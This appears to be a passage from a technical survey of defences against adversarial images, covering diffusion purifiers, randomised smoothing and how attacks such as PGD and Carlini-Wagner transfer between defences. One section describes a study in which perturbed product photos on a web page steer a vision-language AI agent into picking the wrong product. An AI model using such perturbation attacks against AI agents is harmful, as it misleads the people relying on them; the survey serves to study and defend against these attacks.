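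A random purifier may clean an attacked image successfully once and fail on the same image the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates the risk when an attacker needs only one success, for example to log in to an account. If a purifier successfully cleans an attacked image nine times out of ten, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

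Wang and colleagues submitted CIFAR-10 images attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255 to DiffPure ten times each. The system classified 46.3% of the images correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. At the smaller budget of 4/255, average accuracy was 66.6%, but the system classified only 35.2% of the images correctly on every attempt. On clean images, average accuracy was 91.0%, but the system classified only 76.6% correctly every time.

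DiffHammer also improves the attack by concentrating on cleanings that share a weakness, because the gradients that EOT averages can cancel out when different cleanings have different weaknesses. At 4/255, this lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points and accuracy over repeated tries by 5.9 points compared with PGD and EOT. Both drops are small compared with the gap of more than 31 points between the two measures.

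A defender can reduce the randomness by averaging the classifier's outputs over many cleaned copies of the input. In the MEFA evaluation, using 50 copies raised clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy under the L∞ attack fell slightly because the attack already targeted the system's average behaviour. Using 50 copies also takes 50 times the computation.

#### Dependence on the training images

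A diffusion model learns which images are probable, so its training images matter even though they contain no attacks. The MEFA experiments compared versions of another diffusion purifier, trained on different datasets, in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Under PGD with exact gradients, a budget of 8/255 and 50 cleaned copies, robust accuracy was 35.5% with the purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% with the one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures. With a purifier trained on food photographs, robust accuracy was only 7.7%, although clean accuracy was still 82.8%.

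Chen and Lu found that a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 transferred well to ImageNet, but they tested it with oblivious attacks, which take no account of the purifier. A purifier trained on a different dataset may remove these perturbations but offer little resistance to an attacker who optimises through it.

### Changing the procedure instead of the loss

Several later defences keep the diffusion loss and change how they use the trained network. Lee and Kim cleaned each CIFAR-10 image eight times, with little noise at first and more in the last rounds. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, this raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 46.8% to 55.8%, at almost the same clean accuracy. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested their defence with the attack that had broken DiffPure rather than one designed for it. The improvement may therefore shrink under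 a better attack, as DiffPure's figures did.

Nguyen and colleagues use more noise in both stages of cleaning. Their system, NADD, corrects the result at each step so that it ends up within a set range of distances from the input, close enough to show the same picture but far enough away not to return to the attacked one. NADD reached 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, about two points above the previous best. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's method. But PGD was much more effective than AutoAttack against DiffPure, so the 44.2% may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, the protection would be vulnerable to attackers with better estimates.

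Räber and colleagues found that realism also made purifiers harder to attack. They studied image-compression networks, which also train without attacks. Some minimise only distortion, while others add a loss term for realism, which encourages the distribution of reconstructed images to match that of natural ones. NRP and CAFD use discriminator losses for the same purpose. On ImageNet, against attacks that took the defence into account and had a budget of 4/255, one network kept 16.3% accuracy at its low-realism setting and 34.5% at its high-realism setting. The attacks normally used only ten steps of PGD, so stronger attacks could lower these accuracies.

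#### Searching for a probable image

Hoang and colleagues take the opposite approach to randomness. Their system, PurSAMERE, uses the denoising loss a second time, after training. For a fixed noise scale σ, define

R(x) = average over z of ‖ z − ẑ(x + σz) ‖²

Training adjusts the network to reduce this error on fixed images. To clean an input, PurSAMERE keeps the trained network fixed and searches for a nearby image where R is low and stays low after any small shift. The second condition avoids narrow dips in R caused by the network's mistakes. Hoang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the cleaned image approaches a local peak in the probability of images as σ shrinks.

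PurSAMERE uses the same stored noise patterns every time, so the same input always gives the same output and an attacker gains nothing by submitting it repeatedly. Hoang and colleagues cite experiments in which random purifiers lost most of their accuracy once the attacker knew the random numbers as well as the networks. They report significant gains over earlier methods when the attacker knows PurSAMERE's stored patterns. A server that draws fresh random numbers would not normally reveal them, so this comparison is a worst case for random purifiers. The objective still does not include the decision boundary, and the nearest probable image may belong to the wrong class.

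#### Shared weaknesses

Keeping a purifier secret gives limited protection, because attacks computed through a different purifier can still work against it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes attacks computed through one public diffusion purifier and applied to eight other defences, including filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion purifiers. The attacker could neither inspect nor query the target purifier. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that all the systems had classified correctly before the attack.

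The average includes simple, easily defeated filters, and every system used the same classifier, which the attacker knew. But attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers, so the shared classifier alone cannot explain the success. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar overlap among autoencoders trained for MagNet. Purifiers that learn to restore the same kind of images appear to have similar weaknesses.

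### Purifiers on web pages read by AI agents

In a November 2026 study, Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers outside image classification. An AI agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose the product that matched a request from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product, within an L∞ budget of 64/255, to make the agent choose it. The attacker optimised the perturbations to survive the compression and resizing common on websites, and knew the agent's model but not the purifier.

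With a shortened version of the *Divide and Conquer* purifier, accuracy on 60 attacked web pages was 85.0%. Lin and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and added random noise, adjusted to lose no more accuracy on clean pages than the purifier's 3.0 points. With these defences, accuracy on the attacked pages was at most 40.0%. The purifier's diffusion model had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without web pages or attacks. This is good evidence that the denoising loss can protect against an unfamiliar attack on an unfamiliar task if the attacker does not know about the defence.

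When the attacker optimised through the purifier, accuracy with the purifier fell to 57.5%, compared with 8.3% for JPEG compression. Lin and colleagues call the 57.5% figure an upper bound. Their attack averaged over only two random draws per step, compared with 20 in the main CIFAR-10 evaluations. With more noise over most of the page, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 80.8%, but the accuracy lost on clean pages rose from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

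The amount of noise mattered more than any attempt to tailor it to the image. *Divide and Conquer* adds extra noise to regions that the model attends to, but removing this feature made no clear difference to accuracy. Another purifier estimates how much noise each image needs. It scored 56.7% against the full set of oblivious attacks, while a fixed noise level with the same effect on clean accuracy scored 75.0%. The perturbations were smooth enough to resemble ordinary image content, so the estimated noise level hardly rose on attacked photos.

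## Losses for certified robustness

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound, as DiffPure's falling figures showed. A certified defence provides a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the system's answer. This is hard to prove for a large network, so randomised smoothing instead certifies the majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

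### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all with f and returns the most common class. Suppose f assigns that class to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

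R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32. A radius of 0.5 at the same noise level requires p = 0.977. A more general form of the theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class and can give a larger radius.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift does most damage if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to it. The majority class then keeps a probability of

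Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.2 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.68 at worst. A perturbation of size 0.32 can lower it to one half, at which point the majority may change.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.9993, which caps R at about 3.2σ. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

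Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It holds regardless of what the attacker knows about the system, so the figures below apply to both oblivious and whole-pipeline attacks.

### Denoised smoothing

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing can be applied to any classifier without modification. But an ordinary classifier has not learned to recognise very noisy images, so its votes are split among classes and the certified radius is tiny or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept the classifier F fixed and put a cleaning network D in front of it, so that f(x) = F(D(x)).

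D has an easier task here than in the other defences because it has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. MagNet and DiffPure also train without attacks, but they depend on D working on attacked images that were not in its training data. In denoised smoothing, the theorem covers those images, provided that F(D(x + z)) is usually right for a clean image x and random noise z. Training can therefore target how often F(D(x + z)) is right, which determines the guarantee.

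Salman and colleagues compared two objectives:

mean squared error = ‖D(x + z) − x‖₂²

stability = L( F(D(x + z)), c(x) )

Here L is the cross-entropy loss and c(x) is the class that F assigns to the clean image. The stability objective is a label loss that uses F's own prediction in place of the true label, so it works with unlabelled images, as a logit loss does. Using true labels instead gave comparable results. Label leaking is not a concern with either version, because random noise contains no information about the class.

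They also combined the objectives by training D with squared error and then fine-tuning it with the stability objective. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, squared-error training took 0.8 hours and fine-tuning another 0.3, compared with 9.8 hours for stability training from scratch. They did not attempt stability training from scratch on ImageNet because of the computation required.

A defender with full access to F can backpropagate the stability objective through it, while one who can only query F has to train D with stand-in classifiers. Salman and colleagues call these settings white-box and black-box, referring to the defender's access rather than the attacker's. The table gives the best certified accuracy they found at each L2 radius, with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last row shows results for the method of Cohen and colleagues.

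| Defence | CIFAR-10: 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | ImageNet: 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a cleaning network | 7%, 3%, 0% | 32%, 4%, 0% |
| Cleaning network, queries only | 45%, 20%, 13% | 48%, 31%, 12% |
| Cleaning network, full access | 56%, 41%, 19% | 50%, 33%, 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59%, 45%, 21% | 62%, 52%, 39% |

Without D, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier classified only about 10% of clean images correctly at the 0.25 radius, no better than guessing. With full access, D brought certified accuracy close to that of a specially trained classifier on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was also well below normal, at 62% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet for the full-access systems certified at radius 0.5.

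Salman and colleagues published the comparison of losses as curves, without exact values. The winners were:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Stability from scratch | Squared error, then stability |
| Queries only | Stability from scratch, with one exception | Squared error, then stability, in general |

The exception was σ = 0.5, where squared error alone did better at small radii. This matters little in practice, since a designer who wants a small radius would use less noise. On ImageNet, the combined objective was compared only with squared error.

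Stability training from scratch needed many stand-in classifiers to transfer well. Salman and colleagues used 14 for CIFAR-10, but the combined objective needed only one. Starting from squared error probably helps transfer for the same reason that the pixel loss did in JATP. On ImageNet, having only query access lowered certified accuracy by just two points at most of the radii, but the stand-ins for the ResNet-50 were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, so the test involved closely related models.

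A harder transfer test used the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. The combined objective roughly matched or beat squared error on all four. The test used 100 images with 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 cannot exceed about 0.38, and even then each certificate takes more than 100 queries to the service.

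As with HGD, the more protective loss gave worse-looking images. Networks trained with the stability objective left strange artefacts that squared-error networks did not.

### An existing diffusion model as the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained a separate D for each noise level. A diffusion model has already learned to remove Gaussian noise at every level, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one without any further training. Smoothing needs x + σz, while a diffusion model expects √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z. Multiplying the noisy image by √aₜ makes the two match if the noise level t satisfies

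σ² = (1 − aₜ) / aₜ

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. A single prediction of the noise then gives the cleaned image. DiffPure's many denoising steps would be very expensive for a vote over thousands of copies.

With BEiT, a large classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. BEiT alone classified 88.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.8% for the smoothed system at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

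Much of the improvement over the earlier denoisers came from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% at radius 0.5 with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset, and 55.7% with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 45.2% for the same method with a ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues used. The older denoisers had reached 41%, so the diffusion model seems to account for only about four of the 22 points between 41% and 63.0%. Even so, a diffusion model trained with squared error, without reference to any classifier, slightly outperformed smaller networks trained with the stability objective.

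The diffusion model is strong partly because of the range of noise it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models with the same loss but different noise levels. The table shows a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that were noised and then denoised once, with no attack.

| Noise levels used in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
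| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training D on additional noise levels helped even when it only had to remove noise at one level. A network trained only on σ = 0.25 also performed poorly at other noise levels, with an accuracy of 16.2% at σ = 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues found that the full random denoising process gave lower accuracy than a single denoising step. Each step adds fresh noise, which destroys information, and the model replaces it with sharp details that may belong to another class. The single-step image is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. A deterministic multi-step method did better than one step, raising the Wide ResNet's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy.

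### Later losses

At high noise levels, a denoiser trained with squared error can output an average of possible images that resembles none of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, illustrate this with a dataset of two one-pixel images, with values 1 and −1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the noisy value is 0.2, the output with the lowest expected squared error is tanh(0.2), or about 0.2, which resembles neither image. They therefore used a consistency model, which learns to produce in one step the image that a deterministic diffusion process would eventually reach (1 in this example).

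A realistic output may still show the wrong thing, so they fine-tuned the consistency model to keep its output close to the original. They compared three distances for this purpose. LPIPS is a feature loss that uses a separate pretrained network and is designed to reflect how similar two images look to people. These are certified accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a vision transformer:

| Fine-tuning loss | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
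|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| L1 pixel loss | 89.4% | 76.4% | 59.6% | 31.4% |
| L2 pixel loss | 90.0% | 77.0% | 59.8% | 33.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% |

The pixel losses did not help, while LPIPS added about two points at most of the radii. The gains are small for a test of 500 images, but their direction agrees with the HGD experiments, where comparing features also worked better than comparing pixels.

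*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) instead fine-tunes the denoiser through the fixed classifier, as the stability objective does, but replaces cross-entropy with the Brier loss, the squared error of the predicted class probabilities. The gradient of this loss with respect to those probabilities shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so images that are already classified correctly with high confidence have less influence on training. A second term penalises overconfident mistakes, which arise when the denoiser produces a realistic image of the wrong class.

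Training a defence through one classifier can limit how well it transfers to others. Li and colleagues tested Diffusion Calibration, which fine-tunes a diffusion model with guidance from a Wide ResNet. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy with the Wide ResNet was 59.2% for Diffusion Calibration and 59.8% for LPIPS fine-tuning. With a ResNet-56, Diffusion Calibration fell to 52.6% and LPIPS fine-tuning to 57.6%. The two methods use different kinds of generative model, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

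Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that a stability loss would also suit diffusion denoisers better than squared error, but that retraining such large models with it takes too much computation. They adapt the classifier instead. For each training image, they search for a noise pattern that makes the cleaned image hard to classify, then train the classifier on that cleaned image. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2% with an unmodified classifier, 57.0% after training on randomly noised and cleaned images, and 62.8% after training on the hard-to-classify images. On 100 ImageNet images, the corresponding figures were 62%, 68% and 74%. These gains are much larger than those from changing D's loss, but the owner has to retrain every classifier that needs protection.

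Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, go further and merge D and F into one network. For image i, let uᵢ be the network's representation at one noise level and vᵢ its representation at the adjacent level, with the same noise pattern. The central part of the pretraining loss is

−log( exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ) / 0.2) / Σⱼ exp(s(uᵢ, vⱼ) / 0.2) )

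where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all images in the batch. The loss is low when two noisy versions of the same image are more alike than versions of different images. The network never has to restore a pixel. Fine-tuning with class labels then turns it into a classifier.

On ImageNet, this merged network reached a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5 and 27.0% at radius 2.0. A diffusion denoiser in front of a classifier, with the classifier matching the merged network's parameter count, reached 61.0% and 21.2%. The merged network took 6 seconds to certify one image with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 3 minutes and 52 seconds for the denoiser and classifier. Its drawback is that it has no separate denoiser that could be put in front of another classifier.

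Other recent work keeps the diffusion loss. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its classifiers with diffusion denoisers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to a guided, multi-step denoising process that adapts to the input. For owners without training data, *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a text-to-image model as the denoiser, using a few images that the model itself generates.

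### What the guarantee covers

The certificate holds for every perturbation inside the L2 radius, including any that the Carlini-Wagner attack could find with full knowledge of D and F, but the attack may still succeed with a larger perturbation. A radius of 0.5 is substantial on CIFAR-10 because it exceeds the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner used to defeat MagNet.

The proof applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, so a certificate based on a finite sample has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. The defender must also draw the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, because an attacker who knew the noise patterns in advance could target those particular votes.

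The guarantee is much weaker under L∞. If an attacker changes each of n values by at most ε, the L2 norm can be as large as √n · ε. A certified L2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to

ε = R / √n

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.009 per value, or about 2.3/255. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, but the certified accuracies reported above for CIFAR-10 are already below 50% at radius 1.0.

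No proof based on the vote alone can close this gap. Cohen and colleagues show that, if only the class probabilities are known, the set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an L2 ball. Other noise distributions give certificates for other norms, such as uniform noise for L1, but D would then have to train on that noise.

The ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by a given ℓ2 radius shrinks as images grow. At ImageNet's usual 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255, less than one brightness step. The common ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0.

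## Transfer from the training attack to Carlini-Wagner and other attacks

Most cleaning networks have no certified guarantee of robustness, and many learn from examples of only one or two attacks, so their designers have to test whether the protection carries over to others. Carlini-Wagner is a popular test because it works very differently from FGSM and PGD, the usual training attacks.

### Attack transfer and model transfer

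Attack transfer fits in a table with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy under attack j of a system trained on attack i. The cost of having trained on i instead of j is

transfer gap = A(j, j) − A(i, j)

Both numbers come from the same column, so they refer to the same test attack. Comparing A(i, i) with A(i, j) along a row is less informative, because a high A(i, j) may only mean that attack j is easy to clean.

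Model transfer differs from attack transfer in that it keeps the cleaning network and changes the protected model. Some experiments change both the attack and the model. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a cleaning network called ARN on PGD attacks against a ResNet-110. They then placed it before a Wide ResNet and a VGG-19 and computed oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks on each. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1% with the Wide ResNet and 89.6% with the VGG-19, compared with 88.5% with the original ResNet-110, so changing the classifier did not reduce accuracy here. The comparison does not measure attack transfer, because all three classifiers were tested with Carlini-Wagner.

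### How to read a Carlini-Wagner result

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide attacks into fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, and minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance d(x) for each image, the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. This becomes an accuracy only once the evaluator chooses a limit ε:

accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

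Images that the system misclassifies without any attack have a distance of 0. A single run of the attack gives the accuracy at every distance limit. For example, if five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, accuracy is 80% on clean images, 40% at a limit of 0.5, 20% at a limit of 1.0 and zero with no limit.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should eventually succeed on every image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conclude that if such an attack fails, it has been misapplied. They recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size, or stating a limit and counting attacks that exceed it as failures. Without either, accuracy near zero may result from large, visible changes to the images, and high accuracy may mean that the search failed.

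Attacks sometimes fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. One implementation of the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 86.2% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on distortion. An evaluator who reported only accuracy would have credited the classifiers with 13.8% robustness that they did not have. The limit on passes was tight for this attack, which normally runs for thousands of steps at each of several values of c, the constant that weighs misclassification against distortion. Under the same limit, DDN and APGD were the L2 attacks that came closest to the smallest known perturbations on CIFAR-10, and Carlini-Wagner was not among the top five.

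Carlini-Wagner results also depend on the attack's settings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing c makes the attack faster, but it also makes the attack less reliable. The distance also depends on the target class, so average distances from two papers are comparable only if both chose targets in the same way. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest.

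Accuracy at a stated perturbation limit is only one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the curves of different defences often cross. Moving the L2 limit away from the standard value on CIFAR-10 changed the rank of 17 defences by at least five places. The paper also notes that high accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that readers cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

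Oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks are also a weak test when the confidence setting κ is zero, because the attack stops just past the decision boundary of the undefended classifier and almost any disturbance can push the image back. In the linear model where a perturbation of 0.01 per input shifts the score by 10, if the correct class leads by 1, Carlini-Wagner needs a shift of only slightly more than 1. If cleaning removes 20% of that perturbation, the correct class leads again by about 0.2. A PGD attack that uses the full budget leaves the correct class 9 behind, and removing 20% of the perturbation still leaves it 7 behind. Cleaning has to remove more than 90% of the PGD perturbation to restore the right answer.

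*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested the diffusion purifier DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, but with DiffPure, accuracy was 89.8% under attack and 90.0% on clean images. For a purifier that adds as much noise as DiffPure, this test measures little more than clean accuracy. To test whether attacks on an undefended model transfer to a defended one, Carlini and Wagner propose using high-confidence examples, generated with a larger κ.

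### AdvAE under Carlini-Wagner

These figures can be hard to interpret, as with AdvAE, a cleaning network that Li and colleagues trained with a min-max objective against L∞ PGD. They tested it with the untargeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, using up to 1,000 iterations on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives its accuracy.

| Defence | Attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks the classifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |
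| AdvAE | Oblivious | 96.6% | 62.7% |
| AdvAE | Whole pipeline | 82.7% | 0.2% |
| HGD | Whole pipeline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | Attacks the classifier | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues did not limit the attack's distortion or report its size, so their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results don't support the conclusions they drew. They took the MNIST result to show substantial robustness to an attack that AdvAE had not trained on, and the CIFAR-10 result as a sign that min-max training gives no L2 protection on harder datasets.

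On MNIST, the attack should have reduced accuracy to 0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* puts the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit at less than 9, so a successful perturbation must exist for most digits. The attack failed to find one for 82.7% of the images. Training against PGD may have pushed the nearest successful perturbations further away, or it may have made the gradients less useful to the attack. Doubling the number of iterations and reporting the median distance would help distinguish these explanations.

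An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should reduce any defence to near-zero accuracy, so the 0.2% on CIFAR-10 does not show whether AdvAE forced the attack to make much larger changes than HGD did. Adversarial training scored 0.0% under the same attack but kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. A network's measured robustness can therefore depend heavily on whether the attack has a limit.

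The oblivious attack, which computes perturbations on the classifier alone, lowered AdvAE's accuracy by 2.5 points on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10 compared with clean images. Training on PGD was therefore enough to protect against it, but this is a modest achievement because small perturbations of this kind are easy to undo.

### FlowPure: one loss and three kinds of training input

FlowPure comes closest to a controlled test of attack transfer. Collaert and colleagues trained purifiers with the same loss on PGD examples, Carlini-Wagner examples and Gaussian noise. The loss comes from flow matching, a method for training a network to move samples from one distribution to another. For an attacked image x′ and its clean original x, training picks a random t between 0 and 1 and forms the mixture

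xₜ = (1 − t) · x′ + t · x

The network v predicts the direction from the attacked image to the clean one, and training minimises the average of

‖ v(xₜ, t) − (x − x′) ‖²

If x′ = x + δ, the mixture is x + (1 − t) · δ, the clean image with part of the perturbation remaining, and the correct prediction is always −δ. The loss is therefore a squared pixel loss on the predicted perturbation at every stage of its removal. It has no term for the protected classifier, so the network can learn which perturbations are harmful only from the training examples.

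FlowPure cleans an image in ten steps. At each step, it predicts a correction from the current image and adds a tenth of it. If every predicted correction were exactly −δ, the ten steps would remove the whole perturbation δ.

The training attacks had random settings so that the networks would not depend on one configuration:

- The PGD version used ten steps of 2/255 and an L∞ budget drawn evenly from 0 to 0.05, or about 12.8/255. Roughly 63% of its training images had a smaller budget than the 8/255 used in testing.
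- The Carlini-Wagner version used 1 to 50 steps, a c between 0 and 2, a κ between 0 and 1, and a learning rate between 0 and 0.2. To save time, it did not search for the best c or stop once the attack succeeded.
- The Gaussian version started from pure noise instead of an attacked image, so it learned to generate images, much as a diffusion model does.

The Gaussian version also cleans images differently. It first mixes the input with noise, keeping 85% of the image's strength, and then adds fresh noise at each of the ten steps.

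The protected model was a WideResNet-28-10, and the attacks in the next table were oblivious. PGD used ten steps and a budget of 8/255. Carlini-Wagner used the L2 norm, κ = 0 and nine 50-step rounds of search for c. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under PGD, then under Carlini-Wagner. The figures for purifiers that use random noise are averages over ten attempts.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
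|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 80.7%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| FlowPure, PGD | 96.0%, 92.2%, 91.5% | 80.8%, 52.9%, 66.7% |
| FlowPure, Carlini-Wagner | 96.0%, 87.3%, 94.4% | 80.8%, 28.7%, 75.5% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 89.6%, 88.8%, 89.4% | 60.8%, 59.6%, 60.7% |
| DiffPure | 90.0%, 89.1%, 89.8% | 61.7%, 60.0%, 60.8% |

Neither attack-trained version lowered clean accuracy, probably because, as with HGD, some of the training images needed almost no correction.

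Each version did better than the other against the attack it was trained on, but the gap was larger under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained version scored 2.9 points lower than the Carlini-Wagner-trained version under Carlini-Wagner and 4.9 points higher under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 8.8 and 24.2 points, respectively.

The Gaussian version had almost the same accuracy on clean and attacked images, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20 points below the undefended classifier's. Its average accuracy under PGD on that dataset was still 6.7 points higher than that of the version trained on PGD. The PGD-trained version does better if an attacker can keep trying. It gives the same output every time, so its accuracy stayed at 52.9%, whereas the Gaussian version classified only 35.8% of the attacked images correctly in all ten attempts.

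### Why were the gaps unequal?

Collaert and colleagues suggest that PGD perturbations are larger and more spread out, so a network that learns to remove them acquires a more general skill. They think a network trained on Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which are smaller and more specialised, has more difficulty dealing with PGD.

The first half of the explanation, about size, has some support. The length of FlowPure's first predicted correction can be used to detect attacks, because it should be long for attacked images and short for clean ones. This length clearly separated PGD images from clean images, even when the network had trained on Carlini-Wagner. The lengths for Carlini-Wagner images overlapped with those for clean images, which fits their smaller perturbations. The network trained on Carlini-Wagner therefore predicted long corrections for PGD images, but these were evidently not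 accurate enough.

However, how precise a correction must be depends on the attack. Removing part of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation is often enough to restore the correct classification, whereas a full-budget PGD perturbation has to be removed almost completely. On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained version scored 13.8 points higher under Carlini-Wagner than under PGD. Two networks that generalised equally well could therefore show unequal gaps between attacks, because imperfect cleaning lowers accuracy more under PGD.

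A second set of tests counts against the claim of a more general skill. Collaert and colleagues ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately in both norms, and the attacks again did not take the purifier into account. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Targeted APGD" pushes the image towards specific wrong classes.

| Attack | FlowPure, PGD | FlowPure, Carlini-Wagner | FlowPure, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
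| APGD, L∞ | 92.1% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| Targeted APGD, L∞ | 81.8% | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| FAB, L∞ | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 65.0% | 67.7% | 88.5% |
| APGD, L2 | 16.4% | 51.8% | 89.1% |
| Targeted APGD, L2 | 10.0% | 46.7% | 89.1% |
| FAB, L2 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.1% |

Training on PGD transferred well to Carlini-Wagner, but training on Carlini-Wagner produced the more general purifier. It did better than the PGD-trained version against seven of these eight attacks, including three that use the same norm as PGD, and against five of the eight on CIFAR-100.

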